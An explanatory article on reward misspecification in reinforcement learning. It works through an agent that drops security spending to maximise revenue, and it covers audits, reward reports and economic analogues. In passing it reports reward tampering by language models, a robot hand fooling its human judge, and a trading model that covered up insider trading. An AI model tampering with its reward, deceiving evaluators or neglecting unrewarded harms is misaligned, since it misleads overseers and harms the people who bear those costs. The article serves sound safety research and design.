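# Reinforcement-learning agents that give up security for revenue because the reward omits its cost

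## Reward, revenue and the costs a reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. The people who set up the training decide what the reward measures. Revenue is an obvious choice for a business, which wants it and already measures it. Security is harder to score because its benefit is that break-ins and failures don't happen. An agent that earns reward for revenue and loses none for weak security may therefore learn to spend nothing on security.

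Security can mean a low risk of a break-in on a computer network, a stable supply on a power grid, compliance with the law in a market, or an absence of vulnerabilities in software. The basic mechanism is the same across fields, and a simple numerical example is enough to show it.

### How an agent learns from reward

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes learning as a loop between the agent and its environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's adjustable numbers.

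Actions can pay off late, so the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time and not just the next one. This sum, the return, usually gives less weight to rewards that come later:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 counts as 100 if it comes immediately, 90 if it comes one step later, and about 35 if it comes ten steps later.

Training typically starts from a policy that acts almost at random. The algorithm runs the policy, compares the returns that followed different actions, and adjusts the network to make the actions with higher returns more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times, often in a simulator, a software model of the environment where early mistakes do no real damage. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designer wants, so a break-in during training has no effect on what the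 agent learns unless it changes the reward, either immediately or later.

### Proxy rewards and omitted costs

Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, and sometimes a number that captures the goal is useless for training. In the dungeon game NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and get back out. Agents manage this so rarely that they learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore train them on the game's running score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold and go deeper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

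The running score is a proxy reward, the score that training maximises. The true objective is what the designer wants, including the costs that the proxy leaves out. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy more exactly as a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy, or existing way of behaving. Points probably track progress when people play NetHack normally, but heavy optimisation for points can break the correlation.

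Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use "specification gaming" to mean behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its author intended. When the objective is a reward, researchers also call this reward hacking.

Revenue is a slightly odd proxy because the business wants it, whereas nobody building a NetHack agent wants points for their own sake. The problem is the reward's omitted costs, which are losses that the agent's actions affect but the reward does not penalize. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Moving the box is a good aim, but an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest. Amodei and colleagues argued that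 an agent might then cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task.

### The operator example

Suppose an operator runs an online service and lets an agent decide, in every period, what share x of the operator's effort goes into security. Security here means a low risk of a breach, in which an intruder gets into the system. The numbers are invented:

- Revenue per period is 100 − 40x, because effort spent on security is not available for sales.
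- The probability of a breach in a period is 0.2(1 − x)².
- A breach does 300 of damage.

The expected damage per period is the probability times the 300, or 60(1 − x)². The operator's true objective is revenue minus expected damage:

V(x) = 100 − 40x − 60(1 − x)²

If the reward is revenue alone, the agent maximizes its reward by setting x to zero, because each unit of x reduces revenue by 40.

| Security share x | Revenue | Breach probability | Expected damage | True value |
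|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 60 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 86.7 | 8.9% | 26.7 | 60 |
| 2/3 | 73.3 | 2.2% | 6.7 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 60 | 0% | 0 | 60 |

The best choice for the operator is x = 2/3. Increasing security costs 40 per unit of x in lost revenue and saves 120(1 − x) per unit in expected damage. The saving is three times the cost at x = 0, shrinks as x grows, and equals the cost when 1 − x = 1/3. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) discusses the Gordon-Loeb model, an economic model of how much a firm should spend on protecting its information. It uses the same rule that a firm should spend until the marginal benefit has fallen to the marginal cost. Compared with the best policy, the revenue-only agent brings in 26.7 more revenue per period but incurs 53.3 more in expected damage.

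Making the agent more patient doesn't help. Every period is the same, so with γ at 0.9 each total is ten times its per-period value, and x = 0 still earns the most revenue. This result, and therefore whether the omission does harm, depends on the assumption that a breach doesn't reduce later revenue. If customers left after a breach, revenue would reflect part of the damage and some security might pay for itself.

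Suppose the agent starts from a very cautious policy, with x = 1. Training on revenue lowers x, and at first true value rises along with revenue, from 60 to 66.7 as x falls to 2/3. Over that range, revenue is a good proxy in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*. As x falls further, true value drops, returning to 60 at x = 1/3 and ending at 40. Revenue rises throughout, so an operator who watches only revenue sees steady improvement even while true value is falling.

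Researchers who study this kind of failure avoid the problem by adding a second score. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each of their small test environments a performance function that the agent never receives. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) also fixes the gap between proxy and true reward in advance, so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly. Here V(x) serves as the second score, but a real operator has no such formula.

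Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the conflict a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the operator's case, moving from π with x = 2/3 to π′ with x = 0 raises revenue and lowers true value, so the rewards are hackable. The definition concerns what could go wrong, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that whether the trained policy is good or bad cannot be inferred from hackability alone. In this example the trained policy is the worst possible, because the share with the highest revenue also has the lowest true value.

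The agent neglects security without any hostile aim or software fault, because security effort lowers its score and it has no goal that concerns breaches. If the reward included the damage from breaches, the same algorithm, given enough training, would settle near x = 2/3. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute specification gaming to how designers specify the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. The operator's agent is an example of what *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, calls "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions". The survey lists this as a mechanism of reward hacking in its own right and notes that such neglect can be explained without assuming malice.

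### Faults that look like an omitted cost

An agent that neglects security may do so for other reasons, and the remedies differ.

The simulator may contain a bug. For example, the operator's reward might include the 300, but the simulator might wrongly set the breach probability to zero whenever x changes twice within a period. An agent could learn to move x up and down and then spend nothing on security. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case in which a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk exploited a simulator flaw by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Fixing a bug means repairing the environment, whereas fixing an omitted cost means changing the reward. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction but call it fuzzy, because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task. A simulator in which breaches never occur could reasonably be placed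 in either category.

An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that produces it, for instance by editing the operator's sales ledger to record revenue nobody paid. An agent that merely neglects security leaves the ledger alone, and all the revenue it reports is real. There is limited evidence of tampering in trained systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, in fewer than 1% of trials in environments held out from training. The review warns that such artificial training conditions may not arise naturally.

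Krakovna and colleagues also count simulator bugs and tampering as specification gaming. That makes sense for a survey of everything that can go wrong with a task description, but it is less helpful for correcting an agent, because the revenue-only agent would stay at x = 0 even with a perfect simulator and a tamper-proof ledger.

Finally, an agent may neglect security because it has learned poorly from a correct reward. Suppose again that the reward includes the 300, and that the agent tries x = 0 for only ten periods. The chance that it sees no breach in that time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it sees none, it would value zero security at 100 per period, when the true value is 40. More experience corrects this error but not an omitted cost, where the harm persists, in the words of Amodei and colleagues, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". When an agent neglects security,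 one can therefore work out what the reward as written would favour if the simulator were sound, the records accurate and the training unlimited. If it would still favour no security, the reward omits a cost.

### Externalities and incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem, called externalities, which are effects of a decision on people outside the transaction that the price does not reflect. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the traditional example of pollution. A factory weighs its own costs and profits but ignores the harm to its neighbours, so it produces too much. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of the harm, which would lead the factory to produce only as much as it would if it bore all the costs itself.

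The revenue-only agent's reward corresponds to the factory's private profit, and the breach damage corresponds to the harm that the factory's price leaves out. Adding a penalty for that damage to the reward would work like Pigou's tax. Amodei and colleagues similarly described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities.

An omitted security cost differs from pollution in who bears the loss. Pollution harms other people, so the polluter has little reason to stop and governments step in. The operator that wrote the agent's reward may itself have to pay for a breach. If so, it has a reason to correct the reward once it notices the omission, even without a tax or regulator.

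In practice a breach often hurts both the operator and its customers, so the two problems occur together. Suppose the operator bears half of the 300. A reward that charged for all of the operator's own losses would lead the agent to x = 1/3, well short of 2/3. If the operator bore a third of the damage or less, the agent would return to x = 0, and from the operator's point of view the reward would contain no mistake. The damage to customers that the reward still leaves out is an ordinary externality. *POTs* (2018) argues that a system can cause externalities however complete and correct its specification is, and gives the example of navigation apps such as Waze, which can worsen congestion for all drivers when heavily used.

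Where the designer does bear the loss, a contract is the better comparison. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer to a principal who hires an agent, and the reward to the contract between them. A complete contract would fix the agent's payment for every action in every circumstance, but actual contracts have gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons. The designer may not have thought of a circumstance, may have decided that covering it would cost too much, or may have had no way to express it in a form an algorithm could learn from. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM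 Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models.

Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps, because law and custom fill them. A shop assistant on commission, for example, still locks the door at night, even though the commission doesn't pay for it. An agent trained only on revenue hasn't learned these unwritten terms, so the operator has to identify them and add them to the reward.

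## Listing what the reward leaves out

An operator can look for omitted costs before training starts, while the reward is still easy to change. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue that designers need to examine the task specification in advance as well as judge the agent's behaviour afterwards.

An audit of the reward needs no trained agent and hardly any mathematics. It has four steps:

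1. Write down in words what the system should achieve and what it must not damage.
2. List every quantity that the agent's actions can change, whether or not anyone measures it.
3. Mark the quantities that the reward pays or charges for.
4. For each loss that the reward doesn't charge for, record who bears it and when.

### Working through the audit

The designer first writes the objective in words, because a sentence can include things that nobody knows how to measure. The operator in the earlier example might write that the service should earn as much as possible without exposing the company or its customers to break-ins that would cost more than preventing them. Industry standards may not provide such a sentence. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, found that none of the existing safety standards defines safety in a form a designer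 could turn into a reward.

The list of quantities should start from the agent's actions, not from the data the company already collects, because an unmeasured loss won't appear in the data. Imagining each action pushed to its limit helps. If the agent sets x to zero, nobody installs software updates, reads the access logs or tests the backups, and each lapse points to something that could go wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives a comparable list for driving: progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car.

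A reward accounts for an outcome only if it measures the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them used rewards or penalties to encourage driving behaviour that usually goes with good results. One paper's reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Similarly, a reward for installing software updates does not account for damage from breaches, so that damage should stay on the list of omissions.

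A reward that measures only outcomes leaves out near misses. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, the simplest safety term in driving is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise, so a trip full of near misses scores the same as a careful one. A penalty for security breaches would work the same way, and because breaches are rare, the agent may take a very long time to learn from them. Near misses should therefore probably be listed separately.

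For the operator, the completed audit might look like this:

| Quantity the agent can change | In the reward? | Who bears the loss | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales revenue | Yes | Operator | At once |
| Outages | Partly, through lost sales | Operator and customers | At once |
| Repairs and legal claims after a breach | No | Operator | Weeks to years later |
| Theft of customers' data | No | Customers | Often months later |
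| Attacks on others from the operator's servers | No | Other organisations | Unpredictable |
| Near misses | No | Nobody yet | – |

The column for who bears the loss separates the operator's own losses from externalities. Timing matters because a loss that arrives late may have almost no effect on the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 300 that arrives 50 periods after the decision causing it reduces the return by only about 1.5. If each training run simulates only 40 periods, the loss doesn't reduce the return at all.

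Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward, one of which is for missing quantities. They treat a missing quantity as a warning, not proof of a fault, presumably because some omissions are harmless. Two of their other checks can help show whether an omission matters.

One way to find what a reward leaves out is to check whether it ranks pairs of outcomes as people would. If the reward counts only revenue, a period that earns 100 and ends in a breach ranks above one that earns 99 without a breach, and few managers would agree with that ranking.

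The other is to find the reward's indifference point, the level of risk at which two options have the same expected reward. If the operator adds a charge of 300 per breach, 10 more revenue offsets a 3.3-percentage-point increase in breach risk. If the managers think that's a bad trade, either the charge is too low or a loss is missing from the list.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Even if the reward contains a term for security, the term may be wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three kinds of error and illustrate them with road traffic:

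- Misweighting means that the reward covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a reward might cover both commute times and acceleration, which adds to carbon emissions, but penalise acceleration too lightly.
- An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. A city that wants less congestion might reward high average speed when it really cares about short commutes.
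- A scope misspecification measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors only its highways, the agent may push congestion onto local streets.

An omitted security cost can take any of these three forms, and in the operator example each can lead to the same policy as a reward with no security penalty.

If the reward charges a weight w per breach, the agent raises x until raising it further would lose as much revenue as it saves in charges, which happens when 40 = 0.4w(1 − x). The correct charge of 300 gives x = 2/3, and a charge of 200 gives x = 1/2. At 100 or below, the agent sets x to zero, as it would if there were no charge for breaches.

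Now suppose the operator charges the full 300, but per security alert and not per breach. An alert stands in for a breach, and monitoring takes effort, so let the chance that a breach raises an alert equal x. The expected charge per period is then

300 × 0.2(1 − x)² × x = 60x(1 − x)²

The alert count is zero when x is zero, because nobody is watching. The agent earns the full 100 in revenue and pays no charge, while breaches occur in 20% of periods. An operator who trusted the alert count would conclude that security was perfect.

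As an example of an error of scope, suppose the reward charges 300 for a breach only if the company discovers it within the same quarter, and the company discovers one in three breaches that quickly. The average charge per breach falls to 100, and x returns to zero.

A cost that the reward leaves out altogether is harder to classify. Pan and colleagues define misweighting as a disagreement about the importance of things that both rewards include, so a missing cost doesn't fit the definition, even though it resembles a weight of zero. In one of their examples, a simulated pandemic, the true objective balances health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy ignores political cost. They class this as ontological. The label has no effect on what the agent learns, but it matters for the repair. An operator can fix a weight that is too low by raising it, but to add a missing cost, the operator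 needs a new measurement and may not know how to make it.

In the third step of the audit, the auditor should record not only a yes or no but also the size of the penalty in the reward, exactly what it measures, and which systems and period it covers. Not every error in a reward does harm. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine misspecified rewards, and the true reward dropped in five cases.

### Using past failures as a checklist

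Designers can also look for omissions that have caused problems for others. The best-known catalogue is the list of specification-gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, began publishing in 2018. She merged several existing lists, and researchers have since submitted more examples through an online form. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020, and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list stored in April 2024, has 62. AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* refers to over 70 empirical examples.

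Most of these entries concern something other than an omitted cost. To get a rough idea of the mix, one can take every fifth entry in the 2024 copy, which gives 12, and apply the following rule in order:

1. If the system altered the record, sensor or program that produces its score, the entry is tampering.
2. Otherwise, if the behaviour relies on the simulator doing something its makers didn't intend, it is a simulator bug.
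3. Otherwise, if the system did well at the rewarded activity but caused a loss that the score doesn't charge for, it is an omitted cost.
4. Everything else goes under "other", which consists mostly of scores that a system can earn without doing the intended job.

| Entry | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | A simulated creature, scored on its height, used a physics bug to leave the simulated area | Simulator bug |
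| Eurisko, fleet | A program won a war game with a huge fleet of stationary, defenceless ships | Other |
| Self-intersection | A creature pushed one leg into the other and slid along the ground | Simulator bug |
| Go pass | A Go program learned to pass forever | Other |
| Indolent Cannibals | Creatures bred young in order to eat them, because giving birth cost no energy | Omitted cost |
| Minitaur | A robot that should have carried a ball on its back wedged it in a leg joint | Other |
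| Overkill | A game agent killed the first enemy over and over | Other |
| Program repair, sorting | A repair program made a sorting routine output an empty list, which passed the test | Other |
| Reward modeling, Montezuma | An agent earned reward for seeming to grab a key | Other |
| Roomba | A robot vacuum drove backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back | Omitted cost |
| Superweapons | Game characters merged weapons, apparently through a networking fault | Simulator bug |
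| Walking up walls | Simulated robots wiggled over walls instead of going around them | Simulator bug |

The total is two omitted costs, four simulator bugs, six others and no tampering. Someone else might sort a few entries differently. For example, the cannibals could count as a simulator bug, since the missing energy cost is part of the simulated world. Tampering does occur elsewhere in the list. A program called GenProg was scored by comparing its output with a file of correct answers, and it deleted the file and output nothing.

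Entries from every group can suggest questions for the audit:

- Could a breach happen where no sensor or log would record it? (Roomba)
- Which actions are free in the simulator but costly in reality? (Indolent Cannibals)
- Can the agent earn the same reward repeatedly without making progress? (Overkill)
- Can the agent change the files or accounts that supply its score? (GenProg)

Only a few entries involve safety or damage that the score left out. The clearest is the Roomba, whose owner rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors to teach it not to bump into things. It received no penalty for collisions in reverse. The closest parallel for an operator is a penalty that covers the company's main servers while the agent neglects the ones that nobody monitors.

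In a hide-and-seek experiment on the same list, the hiders would in rare cases take a box and run with it endlessly unless the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. The list's most famous entry, a racing boat, is the other clear case of damage that the reward didn't penalize.

### The CoastRunners boat

In the video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what happened when the company trained an agent on the game's score, which its researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

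The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. Its score still averaged 20% higher than human players' scores, and was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The boat's score had two separate faults, although people usually tell the story as one about a boat that never finished. The score rewarded hitting targets as a proxy for racing, and it didn't penalize fires or collisions. A designer who noticed only that the boat didn't finish might have added a large bonus for crossing the line. The boat would then probably have raced, but the score would still not have discouraged crashes that didn't slow it down. If the designer had only penalized collisions, the boat might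 have kept circling the lagoon but collided less.

The audit would have caught both faults before training. The written objective would include finishing the race, and the list of things that steering can change would include collisions, but neither would be marked as covered by the reward.

### What the catalogues leave open

The catalogues cannot show how often agents behave like this, because people submit examples that surprised them, not training runs in which nothing odd happened. Seventy failures could come from a hundred runs or from millions.

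Dharna and colleagues checked their cases more carefully than most. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts from the researchers involved, and the rest come from public descriptions. But they too chose cases that were surprising, and they mostly left out staged tests, such as one in which a language model playing a stock trader traded on inside information and tried to cover it up.

This way of collecting cases probably makes omitted security costs look rarer than they are. An agent that spends a little less on protection each month isn't striking to watch on video, and nobody may notice until something breaks. Some language model failures are also hard to classify. According to AI Impacts, Krakovna considers it a judgement call whether they are specification gaming or a lack of ability.

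The review by Knox and colleagues comes closer to measuring how common faulty rewards are, because it includes every paper on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars that they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, along with some from more specialised venues. Most of the rewards failed the first three checks, and there were some tests that all of them failed. This suggests that faulty rewards are common in published research on driving, but it doesn't show how often they lead to dangerous policies.

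The people who collected these failures offer only partial remedies. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. It also suggested having people rate the agent's behaviour, and thought a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat from circling. A third suggestion was to train the agent on many similar games so that it could infer a common-sense reward for a new one. OpenAI pointed out that this could go wrong, particularly for safety. An agent that had learned from racing games that leaving the road matters little might apply that lesson in a setting where it matters a great deal.

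Krakovna and colleagues also discuss learning the reward from human feedback, since people often find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to define one. But an agent can learn to fool the person judging it, as one simulated robot hand did by hovering between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. More feedback can correct such errors, but in 2020 the group considered the general problem far from solved.

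Tampering may be harder to train away. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that in the experiment by Denison and colleagues described earlier, neither retraining the models not to game their tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated tampering.

Adding a missing penalty to the reward, as the hide-and-seek researchers did, works only for losses somebody has thought of, so losses that the audit misses need other methods.

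### Documenting the audit

People easily forget an audit once the agent is earning money, and the list goes out of date as the business changes. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document that records what a system optimises and why, for designers to keep updating after deployment. The document has six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's connections with institutions and the people it affects, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance.

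The section on intent fits the audit closely. Designers state the goal and list the performance metrics, which are mostly the quantities in the reward. They separately list oversight metrics, which need watching but aren't in the reward, and explain why they left each one out. They also describe known cases of reward hacking in the same field, which they can look for in the catalogues.

The operator's entry might read as follows:

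| Part of the report | Operator's entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Earn revenue without exposing the company or its customers to breaches that would cost more than preventing them |
| Performance metric | Revenue per period |
| Oversight metrics | Breaches, near misses, share of effort spent on security |
| Why they are outside the reward | No agreed estimate yet of the damage from a breach |
| Stakeholders | Customers, other organisations on the network |
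| Update triggers | Any breach, or a security share below 1/2 |
| Changelog | Date, change to the reward, reason |

Writing the omission out like this makes it plain to anyone who reads the report. A manager who sees "no agreed estimate yet" can ask for one before training begins. The update trigger gives the operator a reason to review the omission even while revenue is rising.

Even a good score on an oversight metric needs careful interpretation. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in text-based versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, which keep a second score hidden from the agent. In several environments, the models earned high visible reward but poor hidden scores. In a test of whether the model could be safely interrupted, the hidden score was high only because the model had misunderstood the environment. An operator with no breaches this quarter may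 likewise have been lucky, which is a reason to record the security share as well as the breaches.

Gilbert and colleagues accept that designers can't describe every effect in advance, partly because a deployed system changes its surroundings. For instance, if the operator's agent became known for weak security, it might attract more intruders, and the breach probabilities used in training would no longer hold. They therefore include a changelog and a schedule for revisiting the report. They provide worked examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, but no evidence that teams that write such reports have fewer failures. The 2022 white paper recommends that outside regulators use the reports to monitor systems in safety-critical fields, so that an operator could not leave customers' losses out of its reward without telling anyone.

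## Predicting whether the agent will give up security

Omitting a cost from the reward does harm only if training leads the agent to let that cost grow. This depends mostly on whether protection takes effort away from sales, and on how much of the damage from a breach is reflected in the reward, for example as lost business. An operator can often work out both before training.

### When optimisation drives security to its minimum

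Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of an agent whose objective covers only some of the things a person values. The model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, such as revenue and security, and the person's utility U rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, so more of one attribute uses up resources that could have supported another.
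- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.
- The proxy utility depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- The agent changes the state gradually until proxy utility gets as high as the resources allow, or grows without limit.

By Theorem 1, if an agent eventually settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If security were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue. The new state would be possible and would have a higher proxy utility, so the agent would not have settled in the old one.

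The operator example fits this model if we define security as the negative of expected damage, so that it ranges from −60 to 0. Revenue and security compete for the same effort, and the reward counts only revenue, so by Theorem 1 security falls to its minimum of −60, where x is zero.

Ending at the floor isn't always a mistake, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. If a breach did 100 of damage or less, zero security would be the operator's best choice too. Theorem 2 therefore asks when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually make the person worse off. The proof runs roughly as follows:

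1. Choose any level of utility u, however low, and consider all the possible states with utility of at least u. Assume that this set is compact, which means that it is closed and bounded. One of its states then has the highest proxy utility.
2. Starting from that state, lower security a little and use the freed resources to raise revenue. Proxy utility goes up.
3. The new state is possible as long as security has room to fall. Since it has more proxy utility than any state with utility of at least u, its own utility must be below u.
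4. The agent keeps raising proxy utility towards the highest possible level, so it ends up below u as well.

Under the assumption in step 1, no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the state stays both possible and acceptable. The theorem's converse also holds, so if the assumption fails for some u, an agent could fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to u or higher.

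When the assumption holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. They prove that the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. The proof also assumes that the attributes contribute separately to U and C, and that every increase uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Past some point, extra revenue adds very little utility, while the security given up for it still matters.

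Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. Compared with the best allocation, revenue and engagement gain about 4.1 between them, while diversity and well-being lose 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level each time.

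The theorem guarantees an arbitrarily large loss only if true value can fall low enough. In the operator example, true value can't fall below 40, its level with no security. If a breach did 3,000 of damage, the same policy would have a true value of −500. So the size of the loss depends on how low true value can fall when nobody protects the omitted attribute, which an operator can estimate during the audit.

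### The same problem with human workers

Economists reached a similar result for employees three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

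In the model, the cost of working depends only on the total attention the worker gives to all tasks, so each hour spent on one task takes an hour away from another. Pay is a fixed wage plus α times a measure of performance. If only the second task affects the measure and α is above zero, an hour on the second task earns the worker more than an hour on the first, so the worker gives the first task no attention.

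Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. They prove the best contract of this form is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. The proof assumes people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the contractor does that much and has no reason to object to dividing it between speed and care as the owner asks.

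An agent trained from scratch has no willingness to do a job for a fixed wage. A fixed wage corresponds to a reward that is the same whatever the agent does, and the algorithm can't learn anything from such a reward. An operator who wants the agent to learn to sell therefore has to reward sales and deal with the resulting incentive to neglect everything else.

Two other remedies from the 1991 paper are easier to apply to the agent. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restrict what a worker may do when incentives can't direct the work. The operator could give security to a separate team with its own budget and let the agent control only the effort spent on sales. The agent could then no longer gain revenue by cutting x, but its sales decisions might still create risks, for example if it gave business partners access to customers' data.

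Some evidence suggests that firms behave as this theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies in which the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure individual sales. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales after royalties but managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. These patterns could have other explanations, and they concern people, who can care about a job for reasons other than pay.

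### When security doesn't compete with revenue

Both models depend on competition between tasks. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard terms. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

Suppose instead that security costs the operator no revenue, perhaps because updates install themselves overnight. Revenue is then 100 whatever the value of x, and lowering x frees nothing that the agent could use for sales, so the argument behind Theorem 1 no longer applies. Because every level of security earns the same reward, training doesn't push x in either direction, and its final value depends on where the agent started and on chance. An agent that starts out cautious may stay cautious, but the reward doesn't ensure this.

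If security also raises revenue, training on revenue can improve security. For example, well-maintained servers may be both harder to break into and faster for customers. If raising security x from 0 to 1 increased revenue from 100 to 110, the agent would choose full security even without a penalty for breaches. Most real measures probably fall somewhere between helping and hurting revenue, so it makes sense to check each one separately. An agent trained only on revenue might keep the servers maintained but remove an extra login step that drives customers away.

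The theorems also assume that the proxy utility always rises with revenue, which may not be true. If the operator stopped rewarding revenue above 80 per period, an agent that started at x = 1 would have no reason to cut security below x = 1/2, where revenue reaches 80. It would also have no reason to stay at 1/2, since every x from 0 to 1/2 earns the same capped reward.

The theorems also assume that the agent fully optimises the proxy. A weak agent, or one whose training stops early, may never reach the harmful policies, so experiments have compared agents of different capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting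 the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

Marklund and colleagues also note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They consider it unclear whether the scenarios in papers such as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* would be easy to avoid. That paper's theorems concern an agent that has unlimited time to optimise one fixed proxy, and an operator who checks the results every month is in a better position than that.

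### What happens if the operator can intervene

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two changes to the set-up. The first requires the agent to keep every unrewarded attribute at its starting value. Any gain in proxy utility is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the rewarded attributes correctly. The operator's agent could still raise revenue through better prices or advertising, but not by cutting security. This is difficult because the agent would have to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

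The second change lets a person switch the agent off or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the agent destroys a great deal of security for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unrewarded attribute only when doing so helps to raise a rewarded one.

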